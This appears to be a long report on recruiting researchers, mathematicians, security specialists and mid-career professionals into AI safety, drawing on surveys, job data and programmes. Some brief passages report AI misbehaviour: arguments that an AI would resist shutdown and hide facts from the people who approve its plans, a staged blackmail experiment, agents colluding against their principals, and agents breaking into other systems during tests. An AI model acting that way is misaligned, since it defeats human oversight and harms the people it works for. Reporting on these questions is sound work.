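In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two large conferences. Gates published eleven of the interviews in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) and analysed all 97 with Maheen Shermohammed in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023).

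Gates began by asking the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and whether they expected machines with very general abilities. Gates then presented the arguments that a highly capable system would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach its goal once it is off. As an example, Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and learns to leave out whatever might make people refuse. Gates ended by asking whether the researchers had heard of AI alignment and what might lead them to work on it.

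Many doubted the premise because they thought such general machines were far away or impossible with current methods. Others replied that engineers would test a system before giving it any power, or that a machine would not want to survive unless someone designed it to. Some thought that misuse by people, or the faults of systems already in use, deserved attention instead. The objection about survival looks weaker since the blackmail experiment by Anthropic's fellows, although that test was staged.

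Five or six months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those shares are high for one conversation, but the respondents were reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and "something new" could be as small as reading a paper.

Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductory texts on AI safety, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). The respondents preferred technical pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their peers, such as Jacob Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI*, to long philosophical arguments. The sample was small, so the ranking is rough. It also doesn't show whether respondents were responding to a text's style or its author's standing, because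 the popular texts were both technical and by insiders. Still, the results gave recruiters reason to reconsider giving professors the books that had worked on undergraduates.

### Arkose, peer workshops and grants

Gates later founded Arkose, which offered calls to professors, doctoral students and experienced engineers. Advisers discussed the caller's research, suggested related safety problems and explained who might fund the work. By its own account, Arkose held just over 300 first calls between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, and nearly four in five callers said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. It then closed for lack of money.

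Those results don't show how many of the callers moved into safety research, and people who agree to discuss AI safety with a stranger are already curious. Still, a few months after Arkose closed, the managers complained in interviews with MATS that they lacked senior people most. Even a few professors who took on safety students would have helped them considerably.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has relied on peers instead of advisers. Since 2023 it has held invitation-only Alignment Workshops, often just before a big machine learning conference in the same city, as in New Orleans in 2023 and Vienna in 2024. Speakers have included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI. A sceptical researcher can attend for a day or two, hear technical talks from people whose papers she has read, and go on to the main conference without declaring a commitment to AI safety. This suits people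 who worry about their reputation. As with student clubs, though, attendance is a poor measure of how many people change careers.

A grant requires even less of scientists, because they keep their posts. In 2023 America's National Science Foundation and partners including Open Philanthropy announced $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems. According to Observer's *Eric Schmidt's $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025), the foundation of Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chose more than two dozen researchers for grants of up to $500,000 each, along with computing and access to AI models. One recipient was Daniel Kang, an assistant professor at Illinois who studies whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

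Grants of this kind may change less than they seem to. Bengio, one of Schmidt's first grantees, needed no persuading. The science foundation's projects include work on power networks and robots, which many EA recruiters would not have counted as AI safety. Some of the money surely drew people towards new questions, but some must have paid for work its recipients would have done anyway under a different title.

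### Earlier programmes for theorists

Mathematicians, physicists and biologists may also not see what their subject has to do with AI. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has since 2022 paired researchers from fields that study complex behaviour, such as neuroscience and economics, with mentors in AI safety. Iliad began with a 2024 conference in Berkeley on the mathematics of alignment. The two now overlap. Iliad's *PIBBSS research residency 2026* offers to help academics write proposals to philanthropic and government funders, and aims to secure each project another 6 to 24 months of funding. Academics who know how to apply to a national science agency may never have heard of these funders.

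Timaeus, a research group, set out to attract scientists through singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how learning systems settle on one solution among many. *Announcing Timaeus* argues that the young people already in the field will eventually grow into senior roles, but that the problem is too urgent to wait for them. In late 2025 the University of Sydney hosted the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, a six-week programme for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but didn't know where to start. The British research agency ARIA is funding 15 projects, at up to £500,000 each, under the heading *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

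All of these were small and depended on theorists becoming interested on their own. In 2026 a great many mathematicians became interested, for reasons largely unrelated to recruiters.

### Why mathematicians became receptive

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, told a worried high school student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported the exchange and a new experiment in which Hairer and others gave AI systems questions from their own unpublished research.

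AI results in mathematics soon made his confidence harder to share. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and OpenAI soon claimed to have resolved ten more major problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports these results and draws on interviews with more than 20 people at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. In early August leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for them to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). In September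 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and which mathematicians had struggled with for generations.

Recruiters have to move researchers from fearing for their jobs to fearing that AI will kill people. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times report, describes one attempt. Mike Winer left physics in 2024 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an eight-person nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. When he explained its work at a whiteboard to visitors from Berkeley, they looked at him in silence. One visitor, the postdoctoral statistician Reese Pathak, said AI was solving in hours problems he had expected to work on for years. Winer said he had been through that too and that it hurt one's pride, but that he worried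 far more about everyone he knew dying.

An academic mathematician reports some success with such conversations in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. A year earlier, colleagues had responded to the argument for extinction risk with incredulous stares. They still stared, but now they also asked what they should do. About 20 of them had come to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. They all knew the mathematician personally, though, and the mathematician doubted that the method would work as well on acquaintances or justify the social downsides.

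Many of the people Understanding AI interviewed in Philadelphia were more optimistic than these accounts suggest, at least about the near future. They used AI to search the literature or fill in steps, and expected it to keep helping them. Yu Deng, another of the year's Fields medallists, predicted that people would supply the theories and ideas while AI worked out the details, a view that gives mathematicians little reason to change careers.

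### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who helped to prove the André–Oort conjecture, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and used the press conference to announce that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In 2025 he had co-written a paper on the ways AI might kill all or nearly all of humanity. According to BetaKit, he had told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on the problem was inside a machine learning laboratory. He said he was using the publicity to steer as many people as he could towards AI safety.

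The reaction showed that even a top scientist risks criticism for such a move. One mathematics professor, speaking off the record in a Coda Story piece, called it "a dick move". Luca Ambrogioni, who teaches machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

In September Tsimerman changed course and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jackson describes MAISI in *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“* as a nonprofit that is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. It will work with OpenAI and other AI companies. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, and it is looking for other funders.

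According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the institute plans to have 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027, when the first research semester begins, and 30 to 100 by September 2027. Its $10 million comes to about $330,000 each for 30 people, which is ample for a semester. For 100 people it would be $100,000 each, minus whatever the institute had already spent, so the larger target depends on new donors.

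Hemmadi (2026) writes in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the first group will consist of up to 30 members of mathematics faculties. The offer is sensible for people with careers to protect, because a professor can often take a semester's leave to learn a new subject and return to her previous work if the new work disappoints her. MATS also lasts about a semester, but most number theorists would score badly on its admissions formula.

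The institute will run much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and newcomers will begin by learning the existing theories. It will skip peer review where necessary and publish in lecture notes and blog posts. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman told Patchen Barss that he would be "thrilled to be scooped". Being scooped would do little harm to a Fields medallist's career, but a younger mathematician who spends a year writing unreviewed notes may have little to show a hiring committee. Skipping peer review therefore probably favours people with permanent posts.

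Tsimerman wants to work out from the mass of numbers inside a neural network what it has learned, how it represents the world and how it makes decisions. MAISI also aims to develop general methods for measuring AI's risks. The institute has not yet held its first semester.

### What a mathematician might work on

Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) is organised by branch of mathematics, so that an algebraist or a probabilist can turn straight to the relevant section. Each section ends with an open problem that needs no background in AI safety. Levine wants AI systems to be legible, meaning that people can understand how they represent ideas; steerable, meaning that simple interventions change their behaviour predictably; and cooperative with people and with one another.

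His example from logic concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, the reasoning seems circular, because whether each cooperates depends on what it can prove about the other, and it is hard to see how either could begin such a proof.

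They do cooperate, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem says:

if the axioms prove □φ → φ, then the axioms prove φ.

Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, written □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem they also prove φ. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. If the axioms prove only true things about the programs, FairBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that betrays it.

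This FairBot may have to search for ever, which no real program can do. Critch, MAISI's co-founder, analysed a version that looks only at proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine's open problem is to find out how high the limit must be, which determines whether the idea could be practical.

The result matters for safety because AI agents are beginning to deal with one another, and reading each other's code might let them keep agreements where people would need contracts. Levine points out that it could equally let them collude against the people they work for. But today's agents choose their actions through billions of learned numbers and don't search for proofs about each other. The theorem shows that such cooperation is possible in principle, but it can't be used to predict what two copies of a commercial chatbot will do.

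### Does pure mathematics transfer?

The main doubt about recruiting mathematicians is whether they can solve problems that matter for AI safety. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter thought that many of the field's theoretical problems were either badly defined or too hard. Programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove little about them in general, and a problem simplified enough to solve may no longer have much to do with AI. A working mathematician who had tried some of these problems agreed.

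The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, set a precedent around 2012 to 2014. It often told people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and tried to divide it into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. Another commenter recalled that the institute later largely gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. The commenter asked whether the puzzles had ever won over anyone who would otherwise have walked away, and nobody in the discussion gave an example.

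Mathematicians reply that they are trained to make vague ideas precise. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the ideas needed for a safe superintelligence don't exist yet, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without the answers. He made the case to a wider public in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026). Levine gives the example of a company that wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit" and measures the time they spend on the site. The system may learn to keep them angry or addicted. Defining "benefit" better at the start would have helped more than improving the engineering later.

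Cryptography is the most encouraging parallel. Its researchers took loose notions such as secrecy, defined them exactly and then built systems that met the definitions. The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, include cryptographers who hope to do the same for AI. Cryptography is a fair precedent for writing exact definitions but a weaker one for controlling AI, because cryptographers design their own systems, while the behaviour of a neural network emerges from training that nobody fully understands. RESI proposes to design future systems differently, using designs that AI companies would then have to adopt.

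ARC is a partial test, since very able people there have done this kind of work for years. *ARC's research agenda* praises its mathematics but notes that its one concrete result so far advances capabilities as much as safety. David Matolcsi, who worked there from late 2023 to early 2025, puts the chance that its full plan succeeds close to zero. By his account, ARC's own researchers usually say 10 to 20% for the ambitious version. Two of them replied that the obstacles he described were real and disputed only whether anyone could overcome them. If success meant safe superintelligence, a 10% chance would easily justify spending $10 million, but a chance near zero might not. The case for spending the money therefore depends heavily on a disagreement that outsiders are poorly placed to settle.

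Another difficulty is that Tsimerman expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon, whereas Astral Codex Ten recommends MAISI to mathematicians who feel depressed about Navier–Stokes as important and "un-automatable" work. Some of his colleagues think people will keep an advantage in inventing definitions and theories, which is what MAISI needs from mathematicians, but he was sceptical when the reporter in Philadelphia asked him about this. Levine has said that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of the open problems in the online collection that accompanies his survey. If AI can pose the problems and soon solve them, the skills of MAISI's recruits may be scarce for only a year or two. The recruits could still be useful after that as judges, because someone has to decide whether a definition captures what people want from an AI system, and it would be unwise to leave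 that to the system.

The case for recruiting mathematicians rests partly on their influence. An essay quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that this influence is unusual because AI's progress in mathematics helps to speed up AI research, and because universities supply AI companies with much of their staff. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes senior people leaving for OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risks. It presents persuading them not to go as much easier than turning them into safety researchers, which it treats as a stretch goal. On this view, MAISI would do some good even if it only gave worried professors somewhere other than an AI company to spend 2027.

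MAISI could also draw mathematicians into capabilities work. It will bring them to the Bay Area to work with the people who build the most advanced models, and some may like the work and stay. The first group is small enough to follow by name, so by the end of 2027 MAISI could find out how many went back to their universities, how many took on safety students there, and how many accepted jobs in capabilities work.

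## Information security: a skill that general outreach missed

It is still unclear how much mathematicians can contribute to AI safety. Security specialists are more obviously useful, because AI companies hold secrets worth stealing and already employ people to protect them. In 2019, few people in effective altruism had information security skills, and two Open Philanthropy staff members tried to persuade more of them to learn them.

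### The argument of 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, defined information security as preventing hackers and other unauthorised people from reading or changing information. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) They first argued that as AI systems grow more capable, states and other well-funded attackers will try harder to steal them. A developer may test its model carefully and delay the release, but a thief who has copied the model can skip both steps. Theft also makes races between developers worse, since a company that has lost its lead may release its next system before finishing its safety checks.

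Only a highly skilled and experienced team can hold off such attackers. One more member could therefore do a lot of good, provided she is better at the job than whoever would otherwise be hired, or understands the danger from AI better.

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, some of which handled dangerous information about diseases. Sixteen months later it still hadn't found one. Candidates and senior professionals told it that demand for specialists exceeded supply. A good specialist could earn a six- or seven-figure salary running a large team at a technology company, and working for a charitable funder would add little to their reputation. The job didn't match any standard title. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and it was wary of showing a stranger where its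 grantees were vulnerable.

This is weaker evidence about AI companies, which can offer a recognisable job, expert colleagues and comparable pay. But people at AI labs often told 80,000 Hours staff that security roles were very important and hard to fill, according to its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

The need for specialists to share the movement's concerns is less obvious. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected specialists who shared them to focus more on state attackers and to be less bothered by the drawbacks of the work. When 80,000 Hours published a career review by Bloomfield in 2023, a reader asked why organisations couldn't simply explain their needs to ordinary contractors. Someone replied that a company with altruistic goals had tried this, and its contractors wrote rules designed to reassure customers and told staff not to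 be the reason the company lost a sale. In another case, the head of security at a large technology company heard about the harm a stolen AI model could do and suggested that AI labs buy insurance.

The reader found these examples helpful but concluded that if contractors mainly need someone to explain the mission, a small consultancy could do that for many organisations, and few people would have to retrain.

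Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for security specialists in 2019 at about 3 to 15 people. They thought it would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and could plausibly exceed 75. They added that anyone who retrained and found no such job would still have a well-paid profession. One reader applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google because of the post.

### Why student groups did not supply specialists

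Student groups can persuade people within a term that AI is dangerous, but they can't train them to be security engineers. Bloomfield advised people to spend their first few years somewhere that already does security well, such as a technology company, financial firm or government agency, where they could ask experienced colleagues questions. Small organisations working on AI risk could often afford only one security specialist, who had little time to train another. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested working at Google, America's National Security Agency or its British counterpart, GCHQ.

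In *EA Infosec*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, the head of a Google security team writes that the team included strong software engineers who had moved into security through an 18-month programme. BlueDot's main course, by comparison, takes 25 hours. When a reader asked which parts of the programme's first stage would be too hard for recent graduates, the team's head answered that all of it would be.

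Some jobs also require a security clearance, which foreign students usually can't get. People acquire the skill years after leaving campus, and other employers pay well for it. The median American security analyst earned more than $100,000 in 2021.

The movement's enthusiasm for machine learning may even have drawn people away from security. In *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, an adviser describes people who were already heading for careers in security or other IT work and wondered whether to retrain as machine learning researchers. They were often relieved to hear that they should consider keeping their original plans.

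80,000 Hours told newsletter readers in *Survey results* (2025) that they could contribute to AI safety without ten years' experience or a niche skill. Its 2026 career guide *AI security*, however, argues that most people can learn enough about AI much more easily than they can learn security. Security work also requires the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would, which 80,000 Hours thinks AI specialists don't have time to develop.

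### From a book club to courses for professionals

At first the movement offered little more than advice and introductions. By December 2019 it had a Facebook group for people considering security careers, and 80,000 Hours was collecting names through an online form. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim later repeated the appeal for people to consider these careers. Ladish had joined Anthropic's security team, and Heim worked on AI governance. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours ranked information security among the most valuable careers it had studied.

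That month the Google team leader turned the first part of the 18-month programme into an online book club for EA members. Participants read two chapters a fortnight and met for an hour, about 11 times over 22 weeks. The reading and meetings took 22 to 33 hours in total, plus any practice they did alone. The organiser recommended around three years of engineering experience and warned that the club wasn't enough for a career change. Readers later asked how it had gone, but the organiser doesn't seem to have published any results.

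The first AI Security Bootcamp took place in London in August 2025. According to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, it was a four-week course for AI safety researchers and engineers. Participants would first study cryptography and networks, then learn how to protect the chips and software that AI systems depend on and how attackers can tamper with training data or copy a model.

For the second bootcamp, in Singapore in April 2026, *[Applications Open] AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* instead invited experienced security professionals to spend seven days learning to secure the most advanced AI systems. This fits 80,000 Hours' view of which subject is easier to learn, and professionals can take a week off more easily than a month.

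Heron, an AI security organisation, also recruits experienced people. According to Effective Altruism's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, its fellows spend four months on research projects, working mostly online in small teams with expert advisers. Effective Altruism's *AI Security Fellowship*, which seems to be a listing for the same programme, describes it as part-time, so participants may be able to keep their jobs. By 2026, both MATS and Anthropic's fellowship also had security tracks, and M3 was recruiting senior security professionals.

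Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security. None of the specialised ones appears to have published how many people took part and where they work now, so their effect on the shortage is unknown. The people who run these programmes also overlap with those who recommend them. Nitzan Shulman is Heron's head of cyber security and was security lead for the Singapore bootcamp, and 80,000 Hours thanks him in the guide that recommends both.

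### How much demand there is

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 54 AI safety experts which groups the field should make more effort to reach, and 19 replied. They told respondents to allow for how hard each group would be to recruit and, if possible, to choose "much more" effort for at most four groups. Security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Respondents who worked on governance put security experts first, while those who did technical work ranked them level with the doctoral students.

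The two groups agreed, but each had only eleven people, and three people were in both. Justen and colleagues warned that the answers reflected experts whom their experienced colleagues knew well. They also sent the survey to people at organisations including Open Philanthropy, where Zabel and Muehlhauser had made their case four years earlier. Some respondents may have been repeating that argument, so the survey is weak independent support for it.

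Job adverts are better evidence of what employers want. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Of 645 vacancies at AI companies, 314 (48.7%) were labelled as requiring information security as a main skill, compared with 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645, and the share for information security was similar among its vacancies, at 45.5%. Among employers other than AI companies, about 12% of vacancies required security skills.

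Security may make up less than half of all jobs at AI companies, because 80,000 Hours lists only vacancies that it thinks could do a lot of good. It also made security a priority career a month after the data begin, so its staff were probably looking for such jobs. A company may advertise one job twice, or several jobs in one advert, though Zurek doubts that this changes the results much. The adverts show that companies kept hiring security staff, but not how long the jobs stayed open. The main evidence that companies struggled to fill them is still what people at the labs told 80,000 Hours.

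Still, 314 adverts from six companies make Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast for 2029 look low, even if some of those jobs involve ordinary company security, which they weren't trying to count. The new training programmes may not match many of these jobs. Heron and MATS prepare people for research, but only 52 of the 314 vacancies also required research skills, while 129 required software engineering.

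Demand varies within the profession too. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* argues that money and talent are already relatively plentiful for testing AI models by attacking them, measuring their hacking ability and protecting critical infrastructure. 80,000 Hours sees the greatest shortages in hardware, the security of the infrastructure AI runs on, and verification, which would let countries check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. The adviser who had told people to stay in IT later met many who wanted to retrain as security specialists. The adviser warned them about oversupply and argued that people who understand technology and infrastructure can improve security without specialising in it.

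### What AI hackers mean for human specialists

Zurek's data end just before a sudden improvement in AI's ability to hack became public. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its model Mythos, which it said had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Before the summer's disclosures, 80,000 Hours had written in its security guide that AI could not yet carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish without human help, a judgement that now looks doubtful.

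Employers may come to need fewer specialists. Anthropic and a few partners used Mythos to find and repair faults in critical systems on a vast scale, work that people used to do. 80,000 Hours warns that security specialists' work may not stay useful for long, because AI changes so quickly. An engineer who starts an 18-month programme in autumn 2026 will finish in spring 2028, when AI may be doing many of the tasks she trained for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* therefore says that the value of new training programmes depends on how models like Mythos change security work, and recommends that someone forecast this.

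The opposite argument is that when attacks become easier, everyone has more to defend against. AI can find a thousand weaknesses in a week, but someone still has to decide which to repair first and make sure the repairs don't break anything. Companies also have to protect themselves against the AI they use. An AI agent may have access to more of a company's systems than any employee, and it can act before people can stop it.

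Some employers are already hiring people to work on these problems. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised for a head of cyber safety at Gray Swan, who would lead its work on testing and defending advanced AI systems. The board has also listed a job helping to design data centres that could withstand attacks by states, and one at OpenAI studying how AI agents might attack from inside. Three adverts are too few to show how large this new demand is.

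Companies can use AI for some of this work, but a company that isn't sure it can trust its models shouldn't let them design their own safeguards. Governments are also unlikely to accept the use of a rival's AI to check whether that rival is keeping a treaty. Demand therefore seems most likely to last for people who can design a secure data centre or check a chip for tampering, and least likely to last for people who do routine searches for software faults, which are easier to automate.

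Most people with the skills safer from automation are experienced, so as AI gets better at hacking, the case for persuading professionals to change jobs grows stronger and the case for training beginners grows weaker. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser could promise beginners a well-paid career even if they never worked on AI risk. That fallback is less reliable now, because it depends on ordinary companies still needing as many people to do security work.

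## Experienced professionals: invited in, then hard to place

AI companies advertise for security engineers, but hardly anyone in AI safety advertises for school principals, product managers or public health officials. Someone with fifteen years in one of those jobs has to work out where they might be useful. Several nonprofits try to help, and they have found plenty of people who want to move into the field, but getting them hired is harder.

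### Four organisations that advise people in mid-career

High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs a free six-week course for mid-career and senior people who share EA's aims but don't yet work at an organisation HIP considers high-impact. Volunteers lead almost all the course groups because HIP had the equivalent of only 1.6 full-time staff in 2024 and 2025. HIP also keeps a directory of people looking for work, and some employers invite runners-up from their hiring rounds to join it. In a 2025 memo, HIP reported that the directory had more than 4,000 profiles and had led to 22 known hires, about one for every 180 people. HIP often hears about hires months later, and presumably never hears about some.

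The course has a better record. *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén, January 2026) reported that 359 people had finished it, of whom 76 had moved into high-impact careers and another 167 were taking steps towards one. By May, 79 (22%) had made the move, according to High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program*. Their new employers include GiveWell and the Malaria Consortium as well as MATS, so the share who entered AI safety must be lower.

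Staff at High Impact Professionals (HIP) estimate the value of each new job, reduce it to allow for what would probably have happened without the course, and count no value beyond two and a half years. HIP also removed a few career changes from its records after finding they had never happened. These are sensible precautions, though the estimates are still HIP's own.

Consultants for Impact looks for people inside management consultancies. It began in 2019 as the EA Consulting Network and started groups at ten firms, including McKinsey, BCG and Bain. By May 2024 it had supported more than 30 career changes (Consultants for Impact, 2024). EA Forum's *Consultants for Impact* gives the same number and reports that over 500 consultants had received individual support. That would be about 6% of those supported, but some of them may have wanted advice on giving money away. Staff recommend candidates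 to hiring managers in person. They said in a comment on *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* that their public database shows only a tenth of the people they support.

Probably Good is the broadest of the four, advising people at every career stage and on several causes. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the organisation had roughly doubled the number of people it could advise. It judges its effect by asking people how likely they would have been to change careers without its help. In the discussion under its *We grew ~10x last year*, staff called this method very much a work in progress.

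Successif has turned furthest towards AI. It used to advise on six causes, but in 2023 it reserved most of its individual sessions for people who wanted to work on AI. It argued that mid-career professionals can start work without years of study, and that they can manage and mentor the younger people already in the field. Its staff keep a database of the roles they think matter most, but publish only part of it because they don't want to help people without altruistic motives get those jobs.

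An adviser at Successif supports each person until their career move is complete, commenting on applications and holding practice interviews. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals. Its examples include a school principal who was offered a job as a research manager at an AI governance think tank and a digital designer who became a project director at an alignment organisation, but it gives no success rate. A move can take a lot of work. One person talked to about 100 people before finding the right job. Another volunteered for four organisations that had not advertised for help, and was eventually invited to join an advisory board. A third set a monthly target of five rejections and five unanswered messages, to make failure easier to bear.

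### An appeal to laid-off technology workers

The advisers mostly see people who have already decided to look for work in AI safety. Jen wrote *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* in May 2026, after layoffs at Meta, to reach people who hadn't considered it. She had left a product operations job at Google the year before and now organised an EA community in San Francisco. On LinkedIn she asked people who had lost their jobs to add AI safety to their search. She suggested that they learn the basics, perhaps through a BlueDot course, work out which roles resembled their old ones, and send a few applications alongside their usual ones. She told them that five to ten years in technology qualified them for a lot of what the field needed, and she offered free calls.

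BlueDot gave her a small grant to run the post as an advertisement for 12 days. The percentages below are calculated from the figures up to 2 June in her follow-up, *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*.

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Times the post appeared on a screen | 118,000 | |
| Views of the article | 2,200 | 1.9% |
| Calls requested in the first day | 27 | 1.2% |
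| Calls held by the follow-up | about 11 | 41% |
| Callers Jen planned to stay in touch with | 5 | 45% |

The early losses were smaller than they look. The same person may have seen the post several times, and Jen took her calendar down after a day because she couldn't handle more calls. Another 13 people then filled in a form, so about 40 people asked for help, or 1.8% of the article's views. Some of the 16 missing calls were cancellations or no-shows, and others hadn't happened yet.

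BlueDot found five course applications that credited the post, or about one for every 24,000 times it was shown. It promised to publish the admission results. Jen hadn't put tracking links in the article, so she couldn't tell how many readers had gone on to BlueDot or 80,000 Hours without mentioning her.

In July she added that one mid-career programme lead had won a place at a security residency in Las Vegas, a candidate for an operations job had reached the final interviews, and headhunters had taken up two of her introductions. She didn't report any hires. The campaign gives little support to the idea that laid-off technology workers are a large reserve of people ready for AI safety jobs, though two months is a short time for a career change, and a single hire would justify a small grant and a few days of one person's time.

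Many of Jen's callers needed an introduction to AI safety. She had expected them to fear an AI catastrophe already and to want to know what to do next. Several had worked in trust and safety, which keeps abusive content off online platforms, and thought AI safety meant much the same thing. One worried that a model might put satanic symbols in an advertisement. During a call with a software engineer, Jen opened her own guide to the field and saw that it was far too much for a newcomer. A job board filtered for senior roles was no easier for an experienced product manager. She concluded that someone who knows the field has to guide newcomers through it, which is hard to do for thousands of people. She also thought people who accepted EA's principles were much more likely to share the field's concerns, although being a parent sometimes had the same effect.

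She had told readers that they were qualified, but a commenter on the appeal said that a recent hiring round at an AI safety organisation had drawn a great many good candidates and turned away exceptionally able and committed people.

### Credentials that employers don't recognise

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed 25 others to find out why such moves are so hard. Eighteen were professionals seriously trying to enter the field, with an average of 15 years of experience in areas such as government, law, health care and technology. The other seven led organisations or worked in recruitment.

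Most of the 18 came through responses to the pair's first article, which argued that routes into jobs outside research were unreliable and asked readers for their experiences. People who had found jobs quickly had little reason to reply. The pair also didn't separate people who had made the move from those still trying. Their interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does, and the seven employers are too few to represent the field.

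Their main finding is that employers look for signs of suitability that people pick up inside the EA and AI safety community, while outsiders bring those that count in their own professions. A government official can point to a budget she has managed, but the interviewer may want to know which conferences she has attended, which fellowships she has done and whether she uses the community's vocabulary. Five people on the hiring side described using questions like these to screen for a candidate's values. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging qualifications from outside the community, and nine candidates said they didn't know what employers were looking for.

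Employers didn't always know what they wanted either. One asked a recruiter to screen people for taste, judgment and a "unique online presence" without defining any of them. A product specialist with ten years' experience got advice to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for AI safety, although the job had often meant acting quickly on poor information.

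One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team. The process had eight stages and took eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the organisation's leaders, and a work trial. The applicant would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior post in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer hadn't seen the earlier work.

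Outsiders can learn the community's signals, but it takes time that many of them don't have. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field. A freelance web designer, she became alarmed after watching the AI 2027 video on 80,000 Hours' channel. She took an introductory EA course, spoke to two advisory services, redesigned one AI safety organisation's website and part of another's for free, and went to EA Global in London. Advisers kept telling her to write publicly, which she thought a poor use of most people's skills. She ended up writing about her frustration. In a sequel, *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers*, Marais (2026) reports that her first offer of paid work had arrived by the time she finished posting.

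She could keep working for commercial clients in the meantime. At least three of the professionals in the interview study had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven no longer felt able to go on. Five had started their own projects after months of looking for a way into the field.

### The employers' side

Employers have reasons for their caution. One organisation in the study received 670 applications for a single post. According to one account, each CV gets 30 seconds. Even a strong candidate will do badly in that time if her experience takes a paragraph to explain.

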